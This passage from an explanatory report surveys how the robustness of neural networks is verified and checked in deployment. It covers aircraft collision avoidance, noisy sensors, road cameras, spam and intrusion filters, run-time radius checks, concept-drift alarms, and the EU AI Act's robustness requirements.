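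ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has even tighter limits. Its networks receive only a few numbers, such as the distance and direction to another aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, each with a known range. Engineers can therefore verify a network over whole ranges of inputs instead of small regions around examples. For instance, they might try to prove that it never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Such a proof makes the radius around any one input less important. A range check can reject inputs outside the verified limits, but it won't catch a faulty sensor that reports a wrong but plausible speed. The case for a narrow profile here is again an inference.

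Even in controlled settings, sensors can fail or become noisy, and a model may cope with one problem but not the other. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) tested detectors on eight-channel recordings of earthquakes, signals from a fibre-optic cable in a borehole, and vibrations from industrial machinery. On clean data, every detector was nearly perfect. When Kurosawa switched channels off, simple networks held up as well as CEPHALON, a deliberately redundant network. But in noise with 1.8 times the power of the signal, CEPHALON scored 0.94, while the convolutional networks scored between 0.53 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

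All of these detectors were trained with randomly silenced channels. Without that training, CEPHALON's score in even stronger noise fell from 0.90 to 0.60, and Kurosawa concludes that the training is the main cause of its resistance to noise. But the convolutional networks had the same training and still failed, so something in CEPHALON's architecture must matter too. A factory would have to test a detector with lost sensors and with noise separately, because a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other.

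### Outdoor perception

A camera used on the road has to work in fog, glare, rain and on unfamiliar streets. These larger and more varied changes seem to call for a wide profile, but adversarial training makes models less reliable in fog, even though it helps with noise.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common each condition is. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Kireev and colleagues, adversarial training at the best L2 budget raised accuracy by 36 points on Gaussian noise but lowered it by 11 points in fog and 1.5 points on unaltered pictures. If a tenth of the pictures are foggy and the rest are either noisy or unaltered, these figures imply that adversarial training raises overall accuracy only when more than about 6.5% of all the pictures are noisy. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs, and applying the results to road cameras is an inference. A deployer can repeat the calculation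 with measurements from the actual cameras, using several severities of each condition.

For new cities or new kinds of object, larger and more varied training data have worked better than wider robustness regions. If attacks are a concern, adversarial training may be better suited to medical images than to these settings, given the results of Alhamoud and colleagues.

### Filters that face one-sided attacks

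Spammers alter their messages to get past a filter, but nobody tries to make a legitimate message look like spam. Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages are spam, and the spammers change each of theirs by up to 0.4 in the worst direction for the filter. If models A and B each have the same profile for both classes, they make the following errors. The last row is a hypothetical filter with A's profile for legitimate messages and B's for spam.

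| Filter | Legitimate messages blocked | Spam messages let through |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 162 |
| Model B | 160 | 72 |
| Wide only for spam | 40 | 72 |

B stops 90 more spam messages than A but blocks 120 more legitimate ones. B is better only if letting a spam message through is at least a third worse than blocking a legitimate one, and most people would probably consider blocking a legitimate message worse. The third filter avoids this trade-off because it has extra width only where the attacker needs it to be narrow.

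Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, describes a classifier that certifies only one class, the one an adversary wants to escape. Besides spam filters, Pfrommer suggests using it to detect malware, financial fraud and phishing websites. The classifier first turns the input x into features φ(x), then computes a score g from the features. A positive score means "spam". The certified radius is

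radius = g(φ(x)) / (L × slope)

L limits how fast the features can change with the input, and the slope is the fastest rate at which g changes with the features at that point. The formula works because the design forces g to be convex, so g never falls below any of its tangent lines and is positive wherever one of them is positive.

For example, suppose there is one feature z, L is 1, and g = z² − 1. At z = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the certified radius is 0.75. The boundary is at z = 1, so the true distance is 1. At z = 0, the score is −1, so the message counts as legitimate. The tangent there is a flat line at −1, which bounds g from below but not from above, so it provides no certificate for that class.

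The calculation needs one forward and one backward pass through the network and takes milliseconds, whereas Pfrommer says other certification methods take several seconds even for small networks. It also works in any of the usual norms. The main drawback is that convexity restricts what the classifier can learn. Without the feature step, it reached only 73.4% training accuracy at distinguishing CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, although Pfrommer and colleagues proved that a convex classifier with perfect training accuracy exists. For spam, a certificate that covers only changes within a fixed distance also doesn't protect against a complete rewrite of the message.

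### Noise fitted to network traffic

An intrusion-detection system sorts network connections into normal traffic and various kinds of attack. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) used a language model to classify connections from text descriptions. An attacker can set some features of a connection, such as the destination port and the sizes of the packets sent, but not others, such as the server's response. Li therefore added Gaussian noise only to the features that an attacker directly controls, then applied the usual smoothing formula. The resulting certificate covers only changes to those features.

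In the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, an attacker controls 14 of the 25 features. At an L2 radius of 0.05, LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy on this dataset was 76% with noise fitted to the traffic features and 4% with uniform noise on all features. Most of this 72-point difference came from a mismatch between training and certification, because the model had trained only on the fitted noise. A second model that Li trained on uniform noise reached 57% when certified with uniform noise.

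Li trained each model in the table on the same kind of noise used to certify it. The number of copies is how many noisy versions of each training example Li added.

| Dataset and model | Fitted noise, 2 copies | Uniform noise, 2 copies | Fitted noise, 4 copies | Uniform noise, 4 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 68% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
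| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 82% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | 4% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 10% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

On HIKARI-2021, fitted noise had no advantage for one model and did worse than uniform noise for the other. On RT-IoT2022, uniform noise was far better with two copies, but fitted noise was better with four. With two copies, the LLaMA3-8B model was so unstable that its smoothed version abstained on 78% of connections. Each percentage comes from a single training run and 120 to 168 connections, and Li advises caution about differences of less than four or five points. When the two methods score the same, uniform noise gives the stronger guarantee, because its certificate covers changes to every feature, including the ones an attacker controls.

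Li also used noise on randomly chosen features to certify the models trained on uniform noise. Certified accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 70% when the noise was on the attacker's features. Choosing the attacker's features therefore makes little difference to the score, but it makes the certificate relevant, because a guarantee about random features doesn't cover changes an attacker makes to the others.

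A radius of 0.05 is also small, because an attacker who can change each of the 14 features by 0.05 can move the input by 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19. At that distance, certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 was 69% for LLaMA3-8B and 55% for Qwen3-8B. Each certificate requires 200 runs of the language model after an initial 20, which rules out real-time use.

The worst result came from Li's test of distribution shift, in which a model trained on HIKARI-2021 and tested on three classes of CIC-IDS-2018 was right 33.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The reverse test gave the same figure. The smoothed models never abstained, so even their wrong answers came with a certified radius. The two datasets describe connections with different features, so this is an extreme shift, but it shows that a model can still produce certificates against an attacker when its predictions are no longer useful.

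### Radius checks at run time

A narrow model is easier to trust if it can reject inputs close to a decision boundary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested such a check in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. Like Franco and colleagues, they measured how far an input can move before the network's label changes, whether or not that label is right. The distance was usually larger when the label was right.

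The table shows the effect of rejecting every input below a minimum L∞ distance, for an MNIST network with 98.6% accuracy. The two attacks are FGSM, which takes a single step of fixed size (here 0.1), and Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

| Minimum distance | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | FGSM attacks rejected | Carlini-Wagner attacks rejected |
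|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0% | 28% | 42% | 77% |
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

With a minimum of 0.010 and no attacks, the check would reject about 400 of 10,000 digits. The network would have misclassified about 104 of those, so rejecting them would reduce the errors from 138 to 34. If a person labels the rejected digits correctly, the check is worthwhile when an error costs more than about four times as much as having a person label one digit.

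A model with a narrow profile loses more correct answers to the check. With a minimum distance of 0.05, model A would lose 10% of its correct answers and model B 2.5%. The minimum therefore has to be well below the model's typical radius.

The check was much less useful on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 73.7%. The average distance was 0.0017 both for correctly classified images and for images altered by FGSM. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy, but the type of attack also matters. Carlini-Wagner tends to stop just past the boundary, where the distance is tiny, while FGSM takes a fixed step that can land deep inside the wrong region.

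An attacker who knows about the check could aim for such a place. Liu and colleagues proposed a second check for unusual patterns in the recent distances, but they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. When they mixed ordinary and attacked digits in random order, some attacked digits went undetected. Schwinn and colleagues had more success as attackers, using methods that search for stable wrong answers.

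A radius check can also fail under distribution shift. Certified distances barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the rescaled traffic signs that Franco and colleagues tested. The evidence therefore supports using the check to catch ordinary mistakes and simple attacks on familiar data, but not as a general safeguard against shift.

Exact verification took 11 seconds per query on a network with about 100 units. Approximate verification averaged between 0.07 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the network. Checking a fixed minimum distance takes only one query per input, which may be fast enough for a slow production line but not for video.

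### Alarms for a changed rule

A radius check can't detect a change in the correct answers (concept drift), such as the clinic's new hypertension threshold in the earlier example, because the inputs can stay at the same distance from the boundary. *Concept Drift Detection Using the Distance to the Decision Boundary* (Laanen, 2024) studied alarms for concept drift.

Laanen first tried the radii of correctly classified inputs, but they didn't reveal the change earlier than the error rate did. The final method instead measures how far each wrong answer is from the boundary. A well-trained network usually makes its mistakes close to the boundary, but when the rule changes, some of the new mistakes are further away.

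In one test, each input consisted of three numbers between 0 and 10, and the label depended on whether the first two added up to more than 8. After 5,000 inputs, Laanen raised the limit to 9. The simplest alarm went off at the first mistake more than 0.015 from the boundary in L∞, with the numbers rescaled to between 0 and 1. It took 15 inputs on average, close to the roughly 17 that would be expected for a network that has learned the old rule exactly. Such a network makes a mistake far enough from the boundary when the sum is between 8.3 and 9, which is true of about 6% of inputs.

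The table compares this alarm with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher than earlier ones. Laanen applied the test to the error rate and to the distances. Each figure is the average delay over five data streams, measured in number of inputs.

| Change in the rule | Mann-Whitney, error rate | Mann-Whitney, distances | One distance above 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
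| Limit from 8 to 9 | 167 | 165 | 15 |
| Limit from 9 to 9.5 | 355 | 353 | 65 |
| Limit from 7 to 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 2 |
| Gradual change | 387 | 374 | 209 |

None of these alarms went off before the rule changed. Both versions of the Mann-Whitney test missed the change from 9 to 9.5 in one of the five streams, while the alarm based on a single distance detected every change. A more sensitive method called DDM was usually faster than the Mann-Whitney test but gave false alarms. For the change from 8 to 9, DDM took 37 inputs and gave an average of three false alarms when applied to the error rate, and took 57 inputs and gave an average of two when applied to the distances.

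Adding distances barely improved the Mann-Whitney test, probably because both versions record every correct answer as zero and so depend mostly on the number of mistakes. The alarm based on a single distance did much better, but Laanen chose its threshold after preliminary experiments, and the data contained no labelling errors. One mislabelled input far from the boundary would set off the alarm.

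The method also needs the correct labels, which may arrive late or not at all. Calculating one distance took an average of 60 seconds in the tests with a sudden change and 167 seconds in those with a gradual change, although the networks had at most 24 units. Checking whether an answer was wrong took 0.10 to 0.14 milliseconds. Laanen says the distances take 100,000 times longer, but by these timings the factor is between about 600,000 and 1.2 million. If labels are available, the error rate is the more practical basis for an alarm, at least until someone shows that distances work clearly better on real data.

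### What the law and technical standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. They must also protect them against attacks, including adversarial examples where appropriate. If a system keeps learning in use, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs affect its later inputs.

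The article doesn't specify a norm, a radius or a profile. It requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but doesn't explicitly require the same for robustness. A provider could therefore publish S(0) and leave out the rest of the curve. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the provisions' legal terms with machine-learning research.

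These requirements don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems on the market before their date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

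Many factory inspection systems may not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains that AI used only for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function. This probably covers a camera that looks for scratches, but not one that stops a machine when a hand gets too close. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that AI in machinery now comes mainly under the EU's machinery rules, to which the Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

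Technical standards could eventually make "appropriate" more precise. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the European standards is continuing. The existing international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks, but its users decide what distance to require.

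In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to verify that the trained model is stable and robust across them. This suits a system like ACAS Xu, whose inputs have known ranges. The paper doesn't prescribe a robustness profile, so developers still have to choose the norm and the distances and justify them from the changes they expect in service.
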